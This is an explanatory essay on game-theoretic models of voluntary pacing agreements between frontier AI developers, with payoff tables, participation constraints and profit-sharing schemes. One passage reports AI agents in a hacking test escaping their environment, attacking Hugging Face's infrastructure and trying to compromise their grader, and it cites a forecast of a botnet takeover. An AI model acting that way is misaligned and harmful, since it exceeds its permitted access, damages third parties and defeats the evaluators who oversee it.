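# Designing voluntary safety agreements between competing AI developers

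## Why developers who all fear a disaster may still race

In a voluntary safety agreement, competing AI developers each accept some restraint on the understanding that the others will do the same, though no law requires it. Developers here are companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Restraint is any sacrifice a developer makes to lower the risk they all share, such as slowing development or doing more safety work. People in the industry call it pacing when developers limit their speed so that safety work can keep up with what the models can do. Racing, by contrast, means developing capabilities as fast as possible.

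Interest in such agreements arises because many of the people who build frontier models say these models could cause a disaster, yet keep building them at speed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories did not have to agree on a remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

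Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are among those who warn of disaster and race anyway. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, April 2026) asks what the difficulty is, given that they could talk to one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two possible difficulties, and a remedy that works for one does nothing for the other.

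### Two developers and a table

Two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about, including profit, market position and the part of the risk it bears. A's number comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
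| **A races** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 6 by restraining and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both restrained.

Two developers may race even when both are well informed and neither is reckless. Both know that they would be worse off if both raced than if both held back, partly because of the risk of disaster. But a developer that races alone gets the whole commercial gain, while part of the added risk falls on its rival and on the public, which the table leaves out. The part that falls on others, which the developer therefore ignores, is called the hazard externality. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet.

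Talking does not help here. A and B can agree that 6 each is better than 3 each, but a developer that expects its rival to keep the agreement still chooses between 6 for keeping it too and 8 for racing. If anything, trust makes matters slightly worse, because racing gains a developer 2 when its rival keeps its word and only 1 when its rival races.

### When the disaster would hit the racer too

A payoff of 8 for the lone racer makes sense only if that company escapes most of the harm from a disaster, or thinks it would. But a disaster bad enough to worry these companies would probably also harm the one that caused it. The lone racer's payoff should therefore be 5 instead of 8, with the other payoffs unchanged.

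| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Now A's best choice depends on what B does. If B restrains itself, A does better with restraint (6 versus 5). If B races, A still does better by racing (3 versus 2). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

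Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*, so restraint is worth more only when *p* is above one half. A developer can therefore fear the disaster and prefer mutual restraint to winning, but still race because it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race.

A single developer who takes the disaster lightly can also be enough to cause a race. Suppose A is that developer and still assigns a payoff of 8 where B assigns 5. A then races whatever B does. B knows this and races too, because racing gives it 3 instead of 2. B would also race if it only suspected that A thinks this way, provided the suspicion was strong enough.

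The payoffs in the first table need to change, either by taking more than 2 away from a developer that races alone or by adding more than 2 to one that restrains. The payoffs in the second table can stay the same, but each developer lacks assurance, meaning good enough grounds to believe that the other will restrain. Even there, a promise is weak assurance. If B intends to race, it gets 5 when A believes its promise and restrains, and only 3 when A does not, so B would promise restraint whatever it meant to do. This partly answers Grace. The four could certainly talk, but each would need something from the others that it could check.

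It is hard to tell from what people in the industry say which table fits it. The employees' complaint about competitive pressure fits both, since a developer that holds back alone gets 2 in either. It is more informative to ask what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down. An article in Lawfare quotes one market-leading company as expecting to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. That is the stag-hunt preference, but a developer with an 8 in its table would say the same thing, since it loses nothing by saying so. The statement should therefore move a sceptic only a little.

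In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when each situation arises instead of assuming the payoffs. They model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate between zero and one. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays constant or grows with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

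The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety:

- At low risk, the firms race, and permanent joint pacing cannot last.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the stag hunt.
- At high risk, racing by both stops being stable and pacing survives.

The small table can also represent the high-risk case. If the lone racer's payoff stays at 5 but the payoff of mutual racing falls from 3 to 1, restraint is the better choice even against a racing rival, 2 to 1, and no agreement is needed. In the middle range of risk, however, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop, at least when the hazard rises in proportion to how far development is ahead of safety. The firms in their model care only about their own lost profits. Firms that gave some weight to the harm done to everyone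 else would find pacing easier to sustain.

Developers are not equals, though both tables treat them as if they were. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which the gap between the two players is one of four parameters. Three of its four outcomes correspond roughly to those above: both pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear being exploited. In the fourth, which neither table produces, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. If the payoff of mutual racing in the first table were lowered from 3 to 1, it would become stable for one developer to hold back while the other races, but the payoffs are the same for both, so there is no way to tell from them which one would hold back. Any company asked to slow down while it is ahead has reason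 to worry that it might be the leader.

### Terms for agreements that hold

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium of the first table. The second table has three: mutual restraint, mutual racing, and a mixed equilibrium in which each developer chooses restraint with probability one half.

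Real developers choose more than once and can see some of what their rivals do. Suppose that A moves first and B sees A's move before choosing. In the stag hunt, B matches A's move, so A chooses restraint, B follows, and both get 6. They need no assurance beyond the visible first move. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, so A races too, and making the first move visible doesn't help.

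When players move in sequence, we need a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. Suppose B announces in the stag hunt that it will race no matter what A does. If A believes this, A races and both get 3. Neither can gain by changing its own plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But B is bluffing, because if A restrained, B would get only 5 by racing and 6 by restraining. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches. Fudenberg and Koh apply this standard to their firms, requiring that neither can gain by departing from its strategy after any possible history of play.

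Two conditions matter for an agreement. The participation constraint requires that joining give a developer at least its outside option, which is what it would get by refusing, given how the others would then behave. If everyone would race after A refused, A's outside option is 3, so it prefers to join and get 6. If B would restrain regardless, A's outside option in the first table is 8, and A stays out. The incentive constraint requires that a member do at least as well by complying as by breaking the agreement. It fails in the first table, where complying gives 6 and breaking the agreement gives 8, but holds in the second, where breaking it gives only 5. A developer can therefore be willing to sign an agreement that it will then want to break, so a long list of signatures is no evidence that the incentive constraint holds.

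A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of self-interest, without a court or regulator to enforce it. Mutual restraint is self-enforcing in the game shown in the second table, but not in the first table's game if it is played only once.

Developers have four ways of binding one another, or of appearing to, and ordinary speech runs them together:

- A promise is a statement that the speaker will do something the listener wants. If it works, the speaker has to pay for it. B promises to restrain if A does, A restrains, and B must now pass up 8 for 6.
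- A threat is a statement that the speaker will hurt the listener unless the listener behaves. If it works, the speaker never has to carry it out. "If you race, so will I" is believable in both tables, since 3 beats 2.
- A commitment is an act, done now, that lowers one's own payoff from going back on one's word later. If each developer hands over a deposit worth 3 that it forfeits by racing alone, the 8s become 5s and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.
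- A contract leaves enforcement to a court, which can award damages. Between competitors who want to slow their own products down, it can run into antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrict competition.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

These distinctions took on practical importance on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his personal website. Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not stop training, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In 2023 he had thought that a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. Now, he argued, an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. The 6 for mutual restraint in the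 table therefore depends on how developers use the extra time.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running through a test of hacking skill escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper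 Il Foglio, objected that this is a prediction and that he does not explain how he arrived at it. The objection is fair about the timing, but the incident is well documented. Amodei also faced pressure from his own staff. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) notes that two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, had recently left with public warnings about the race and about underinvestment in safety.

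Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, embedded in its offices, lasting access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need government support, including possible antitrust waivers.
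3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

A second Il Foglio commentary, *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), rightly distinguishes the first of these steps from the other two. The first is credible because it binds the company that announces it and requires that company to give up money, confidentiality and freedom of management. The other two are demands that would also bind competitors. Evaluators let others see whether a company is keeping its word, which supplies the assurance missing from a stag hunt. But they do not by themselves slow anybody down, and they would not reduce a payoff of 8 to 5.

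Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI development, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). But laws take time, and in the meantime, he wrote, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

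Amodei's rivals welcomed his essay. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and pledged to match the first step. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Musk's reply as "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter, but reports that the supporters have different ideas about how to slow development. Musk has argued for competitors to review each other's models before release, while Hassabis wants an industry-wide standards body. Apart from Altman's pledge, these responses expressed approval but promised no action.

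President Trump opposed a slowdown and wrote that only China was happy about it. Smaller firms and several commentators objected that a slowdown would help the companies already in front. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said in the WKAR report that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few best-resourced labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was currently winning the race he wanted to slow. Il Foglio made the same objection, describing a slowdown as a way to raise rivals' costs, since a constraint that Anthropic has already accepted gives it a competitive advantage once the state extends it to everyone else.

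By late November Amodei had turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In a post reprinted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar, who wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, thought this far too little. The delay was still restraint in the strict sense, and Anthropic undertook it without waiting for its rivals. In a stag hunt, a first move like that can bring the others along if they can see it and believe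 it will last, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives them at least six weeks to gain ground.

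## What each developer gains and loses by joining

To write the participation constraint as an inequality, let *J* be the value of membership, *c* the extra cost of being a member (inspections, lost secrecy, staff time) and *O* the outside option. A developer joins only if:

*J* − *c* ≥ *O*

*J* and *c* depend mostly on the terms. *O* depends on the other developers, so the same terms can attract or deter a company depending on what it expects its rivals to do if it refuses. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *J* is 6. Suppose A refuses and races, and B restrains itself anyway with probability *q*. A then expects 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 5*q*. If *c* is 0, A joins only when *q* is at most 0.6. If *c* is 1, *q* must be at most 0.4. The more A trusts B to restrain itself anyway, the less reason A has to sign. The stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because A would match B's restraint with or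 without an agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, B can reduce A's outside option to 3 by credibly threatening to race if A refuses to join. But if mutual racing were worth only 1 to each developer, while a lone racer still got 8, B would not carry out the threat, and A could refuse, race alone and get 8. A more dangerous race can therefore make refusal more attractive, provided the lone racer escapes most of the danger it creates.

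*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, and assumes that they will race if either refuses an agreement. In the worked example, each state values mutual restraint at 2.5 and the race at 1.0, so neither will accept a monitoring burden greater than 1.5. Each would refuse a stricter agreement even if the extra monitoring worked. The same limit should apply to companies, but 1.5 is a high estimate because it assumes that refusal leads to the worst possible outcome.

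Slowing down also costs a developer more once it has committed to buying large amounts of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future. A company with commitments like these has to keep paying for them while it slows down, so it needs either customers for the idle chips or a large gain from the safety agreement.

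### How much of the race comes from the prize

Formal work on this kind of race goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the teams' enmity, which is how much each minds losing to another.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much each cause of racing contributes. Gan models three identical labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed research share, the fraction of its compute used to make models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Labs with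 a research share of 50 percent finish in 18 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, because compute doubles every six months and a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

A disaster at any lab wipes out all three, so they share the hazard. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. At the racing pace, this value is 0.083. A lab that slows down alone lowers the industry's hazard by only a third of that, about 0.0275, and its rivals benefit without slowing.

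The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth three times the rest of a lab's business. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one third if all three were level. If a lab delays by a month, it loses 0.25 percent because its rewards come later (the discount rate) and 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. Together, these losses equal the 2.75 percent the lab gains in safety, so it has no reason to slow down further.

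Under a common rule, all three labs would slow together, so none would lose ground. Each would lose only 0.25 percent to discounting from a month's delay, so the labs would want to keep slowing until another month removed no more hazard than that. Racing labs stop slowing when another month would still remove 8.3 percent. Gan calls the gap between these two thresholds the racing wedge. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples the 0.25 to 0.75. Discounting and this hazard externality therefore explain only 0.75 points of the 8.3, and competition must account for the other 7.5.

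| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but the hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes over 90 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard needs only a third as much reward to justify the same speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. When Gan assumes a 25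 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap and the contest's average share is 44 percent, so the hazard externality matters slightly more than the contest.

These results come from an illustrative calibration in a preprint, and several of the inputs are guesses. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, then sets the contest's sensitivity to speed so that racing labs choose it. The contest's 7.5 is therefore the remainder that the other forces don't explain. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no sensitivity makes the labs choose 50 percent and the calibration fails. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median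 estimates of 5 to 10 percent. A full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind, but anyone who disagrees can't use the decomposition. The 69 months also come from a model in which labs earn nothing from customers along the way. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47 percent.

Gan's payoff formula can also put a value on refusing to join. If a lab's business without the prize is worth 1, keeping to the common rule alongside the other two labs is worth about 1.6, and an all-out race about 0.5. A lab that raced at 50 percent while the other two kept to the rule would get about 2.2. These payoffs fall in the same order as the 6, the 3 and the 8 in the prisoner's dilemma. All three labs would be far better off under a common rule than in an all-out race, but each would still refuse to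 join if it expected the others to go ahead without it.

### Making first place worth less

If the prize drives much of the race, developers could agree to shrink it or share it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stark case for sharing. Two developers each decide when to deploy a system that might cause a disaster for both. Each compares going first with letting its rival go first, and a disaster is equally likely either way. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, sets out Tan's payoffs, which in slightly different notation are:

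First: (1 − *S*)*wV* − (1 − *w*)*D* − *I*

Second: *SwV* − (1 − *w*)*D*

*V* is the value of a system that works, *w* the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss from a disaster, *I* the cost of deploying and *S* the share of the value that goes to the developer in second place. When the payoffs from going first and second are equal, *D* cancels out, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*wV* = *I*. The size of the disaster therefore does not delay the race. If second place is worth nothing, developers rush to deploy as soon as *wV* exceeds *I*, even when they expect a net loss. As *S* approaches one half, going first stops being worth the cost of deploying.

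The larger the possible disaster, the more sharing is needed to stop developers from deploying at an expected loss. Suppose deploying costs 1 and the system is equally likely to work or fail. The second developer must receive a third of the value if a disaster would cost 2, and 48 percent if it would cost 20.

Tan's conclusion conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that high risk makes pacing stable. In Tan's model, a developer that waits doesn't prevent the disaster because its rival deploys instead, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can lower the danger by holding back. Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which fits a race for military dominance better than today's market, where several developers sell competing models. Even so, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race towards something with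 a negative expected value, in this case once the market passes a critical size.

The best-known plan for giving some of the prize away is the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies pledge, long before anyone is close to winning, to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share rises with profits as a proportion of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year:

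| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In an example from "The Windfall Clause", a company that makes $5 trillion in profits in a world economy of $268 trillion owes about $488 billion, just under a tenth of those profits.

Signing early is cheap. A company with a 1 percent chance of such profits would face an expected cost of about $649 million in present value, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. It is easy to make joining worthwhile for every company while nobody knows who will win, and harder once one company is clearly ahead.

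O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen ethical norms among developers, rather than slow a race. The rates they proposed would do little to slow it. In Gan's calibration, cutting the prize by a tenth lowers the racing hurdle from 8.3 to about 7.9 percent, which lengthens the takeoff by less than four months. To reduce the risk from 75 to 49 percent, the prize would have to shrink by two thirds. A pledge that large would conflict with O'Keefe and colleagues' requirement that signatories stay competitive with companies that have not signed. They also worry that companies would use contractual loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying.

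A direct payment to the runner-up slows a race more than a donation of the same size. If the winner gives a share *S* of the prize to charity, the difference between first and second place falls by *S*. If it gives the same share to the runner-up, the difference falls by 2*S*, because second place gains what first place loses. But profit sharing between competitors raises antitrust questions that a donation mostly avoids.

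Developers can also agree to share what gives them an advantage. Under cross-licensing, each developer lets the others use its techniques, which shortens any head start. Kapelko proposes a voluntary version in which a matchmaker pairs labs that could usefully share compute, data or discoveries. A lab would use the matchmaker if the fee was less than both its gain from sharing and the cost of finding and checking a partner itself. Kapelko thinks large labs should easily meet both conditions. But sharing also brings every lab closer to deployment, so Kapelko would set the fee equal to the expected harm from the extra speed and spend the money on alignment research. If too much of that research also improved capabilities, the scheme would accelerate the race. High enrolment wouldn't show that the scheme was slowing development, because labs will readily join an agreement that makes them faster.

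Publishing findings could in theory go further than any of these schemes. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because one lab's research would advance all three by the same amount. Gan shows that the labs would then settle at the pace of the common rule, even with no limit on speed. In practice, labs publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Once a lab made a valuable discovery, it would also want to break a promise to publish everything.

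*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests sharing control instead of knowledge. If several companies and governments could easily steer a single system together, each would have less reason to build its own first. The arrangement would need safeguards to stop companies from using it to collude against the public.

### Why leaders and laggards want different terms

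The leader gives up the most under each of these schemes. Even a simple slowdown divides developers when they are unequal. Suppose a leader has a capability of 100 and gains 4 points a month, while a laggard has 88 and gains 5.

| Terms | What happens to the 12-point gap | Who gains in rank |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Closes in 12 months | |
| Equal cuts: both halve their speed | Closes in 24 months | Leader |
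| Frozen ranks: both stop | Stays at 12 | Leader |
| Speed cap: at most 3 points a month | Stays at 12 | Leader |
| Capability cap: nobody goes above 110 | Closes in 4.4 months | Laggard |

Equal cuts double the time the leader stays in front, even though they sound fair. A freeze preserves the lead for as long as the freeze lasts. Under a capability cap, the leader reaches the limit of 110 after about 10 weeks and stays there while its rival catches up. Each developer can defend the terms it prefers on safety grounds, and an outsider can't easily tell whether its real motive is safety or rank.

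Followers can progress faster than leaders because they can copy them. In Gan's model of two states, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work, a figure derived from the model's assumptions rather than measured. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy and would need 12 months to catch up instead of six, so the leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests. This extra time shrinks during a joint freeze, however, because compute keeps growing. Gan calculates that a follower that broke the freeze after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

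The choice between limiting compute and limiting risk also affects the leader and its rival differently. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), rules on compute, such as a minimum share for safety research, fix how long development takes but leave the risk uncertain. A ceiling on monthly risk limits the risk but leaves the development time uncertain, because nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A leader whose rival is months behind will want to know in advance how much delay it is accepting. It also has the more capable model, so a risk ceiling would probably restrict it first. A safety deadline and a risk ceiling might also be incompatible. In Gan's scenario, a company can stay below the ceiling and keep delay within 12 months only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

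Terms that keep a trailing developer behind may also make it less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to unsafe choices, though the finding comes from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game in which players risked only their own payoffs. A sensible agreement would give the trailing developer something in return for staying behind, such as licences, access to the leader's models or a share of the profits. If the terms favour the trailing developer, the leader would need compensation instead.

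### What a developer knows and its rivals do not

To settle on compensation, the parties need to know what each would get without a deal. Suppose A is far enough ahead that it gets 7 and B gets only 1 if both race, while each still gets 6 if both show restraint. Restraint raises their combined payoff by 4, but A loses 1, so it will refuse unless B pays it at least that much. B would agree to pay 1 because it gains 5 from restraint.

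Suppose B can't tell whether A is this strong or an ordinary rival, in which case each would get 3 from racing. An ordinary A would claim to be strong to collect the payment. If B pays 1, A joins either way and B gets 5. If B offers nothing, an ordinary A joins and B gets 6, while a strong A refuses and B gets 1. When the chance that A is strong is 10 percent, offering nothing gives B an average of 5.5, so B offers nothing. There is then a 10 percent chance that the two race, although both would have preferred a deal.

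A mediator could fix this example by setting the payment at 1 in every case. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no such fix exists in general. In their model, only the seller knows the lowest price they would accept, only the buyer knows the highest price they would pay, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No procedure produces every worthwhile trade if both sides take part voluntarily, either can misstate its value and no outsider adds money. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure misses every worthwhile trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 0.25.

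Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) found a worse problem in large groups. In their model, a group decides whether to pay for something that would benefit all its members, and each member can refuse to contribute. Members have a reason to understate how much they would benefit, and in a large group one person's understatement barely affects the decision. If the cost per person stays the same, the probability that the group goes ahead can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the total benefit almost certainly exceeds the total cost.

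Some of these assumptions fit AI developers well. Nobody can force them to join, no government has offered to pay them for slowing down, and each knows far more than its rivals about its own progress and finances. Restraint also benefits every developer, including those that contribute nothing. However, Mailath and Postlewaite's limit is less worrying for a handful of frontier companies than for an industry of hundreds.

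Both results also assume that one party's information reveals nothing about another's. This is roughly true of what a company knows about its finances but not of what it knows about the danger, because developers train similar models and are likely to find similar problems. Crémer and McLean (1988) showed for auctions that a designer can exploit correlated information by making each party's payment depend on what the others report. These payments can be very large, however, and companies would be reluctant to risk that much on a rival's honesty. The shared danger makes developers suspicious of each other. A laggard has reason to exaggerate it so that the leader slows down, and a leader that wants to carry on has reason to play it down. Rivals may also infer from a company's eagerness to sign that it has fallen behind.

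Unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders, developers can prove what they know. A leader can let an evaluator test its unreleased models, and a rival will then suspect that any company refusing such a test has less to show. But publicizing capabilities widely can increase the risk of disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose two teams have the greatest possible enmity and ability can count for up to twice as much as dropping all safety precautions. The risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. It is highest when each knows both because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. With less enmity, and with capability mattering little, shared information can be safer than private information. An evaluator that confirms only what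 the agreement requires, and keeps the rest confidential, would avoid much of the danger.

A developer that refuses an agreement also risks starting a race, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's seller can refuse a sale and keep the goods. If every developer knows that refusal would leave all of them worse off, some fixed set of terms can satisfy everyone and the impossibility result no longer applies. Agreement is therefore easiest when refusal is sure to start a race that no developer expects to win.

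## When restraint holds without an outside enforcer

The incentive constraint fails in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and rivals who slow down together can't count on a court to enforce their agreement. But they compete repeatedly, so a developer whose rival breaks the agreement this year can retaliate next year.

### Playing the same game again

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, with no fixed end. Each uses a grim trigger, restraining itself until either one races and then racing forever. Each values a payoff next round at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff now.

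A developer that always complies gets 6 in every round, worth 6/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks the agreement gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, worth 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that complying is at least as good when

6 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + 3δ, or δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

This threshold is low. If a round lasted a year, a company would have to discount the future at more than 150 percent a year to fall below it. But δ also has to account for the chance that a disaster, a bankruptcy or a new law ends the game before the next round. A developer that would otherwise value the next round at 95 percent of this one meets the threshold only if it puts the chance of reaching that round at 42 percent or more.

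The threat to race forever is also credible in the sense of subgame perfection, because racing pays 3 against a rival that races, while restraint pays 2. If mutual racing paid only 1, the formula would give a lower threshold of about 0.29, but the grim trigger would fail because neither developer would carry out the threat.

Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round will be the last. Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both race, as they would in a single game. In the ninth, each knows that the other will race in the tenth regardless, so restraint brings no benefit and both race again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) notes that, for any number of players and a fixed number of rounds, the only Nash equilibrium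 has everyone defecting throughout. The paper proposes expelling defectors from the group, which can keep the rest cooperating even over a finite number of rounds. AI developers could exclude a cheat from whatever their agreement provides, but they could not expel it from the market.

The stag hunt doesn't unravel this way, because mutual restraint is already stable in the last round. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't either if the players don't know when the game will end and another round is always likely enough.

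In AI, the obvious candidate for a last round is a system so powerful that its owner's rivals can never catch up. Breaking the agreement could then bring the end forward. Suppose a cheat has a probability *w* of gaining, within the round in which it cheats, a lead that nobody can reverse, after which it gets 8 forever. With probability 1 − *w* it fails and gets 3 forever. Restraint now holds only if

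6 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + δ[8*w* + 3(1 − *w*)], or δ(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.4.

With δ at 0.9, the agreement holds as long as *w* is no higher than about 0.56. Once *w* reaches 0.6, no developer that discounts the future at all is patient enough to keep the agreement, because retaliation does not work against a rival that has already won.

The real size of *w* is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence could completely dominate the losers. They write mainly about powerful nations, but total dominance would be even harder for a company, which is also subject to a government. Whether an agreement holds, however, depends on what the developers believe, because a developer that wrongly believes the winner's lead will be permanent will race just as hard as if it were right.

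### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Every round of a repeated game is the same as the last. AI development isn't like that, because capabilities accumulate, a lead carries over from one month to the next, and the danger depends on how far capability has run ahead of safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which two firms choose their speeds while a safety threshold advances, builds all of this in. Fudenberg and Koh use these symbols:

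- *A*ᵢ is the capability of firm *i*, and *g* is the speed of the safety threshold, on a scale where a firm's full speed is 1.
- *D* is how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. When *D* is positive, the hazard is λ₀ + φ(*D*), where φ starts at zero, never falls, and rises at a steady or slowing rate.
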